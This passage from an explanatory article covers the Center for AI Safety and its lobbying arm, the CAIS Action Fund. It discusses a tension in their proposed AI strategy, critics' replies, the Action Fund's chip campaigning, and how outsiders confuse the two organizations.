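The strategy's goals are also in tension, because nonproliferation requires companies to protect their AI models from theft, while mutual deterrence requires data centers to remain vulnerable to sabotage. A weakness that lets a foreign agency disrupt a project might also let it steal the model. A company could protect its models while leaving its power supplies or buildings exposed, but asking it to do so would be delicate.

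The replies appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and CAIS funds, as disclosed in a note below the essay. The Action Fund has not published its own reply to these critics. Its later campaigning has mostly been about chips, so it has done little in public since March 2025 to advance the most disputed part of the strategy.

### How outsiders confuse the two organizations

POLITICO and a California senate committee each credited CAIS with something the Action Fund had done. InfluenceWatch distinguishes the two by name but covers the Action Fund's work on SB 1047 in its profile of CAIS, so a reader could easily think the charity had sponsored the bill.

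CAIS and the Action Fund state their different tax statuses on their websites. CAIS keeps most of its public education separate from the Action Fund's campaigns. In August 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #62* discussed the sale of Nvidia chips to China and argued that renting out computing power would give the United States more leverage. It didn't mention the Action Fund or ask readers to contact Congress, although the Action Fund began its public campaign on chips the following month.

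Other choices make it more likely that people will confuse the two organizations. The Action Fund often shortens its name to "CAIS AF" and uses a web address within CAIS's domain. In a job advertisement copied by Jobera, CAIS calls the Action Fund "our sister organization" and says the two work together on AI problems. That is accurate, but it does little to help a newcomer tell which of them is lobbying Congress.
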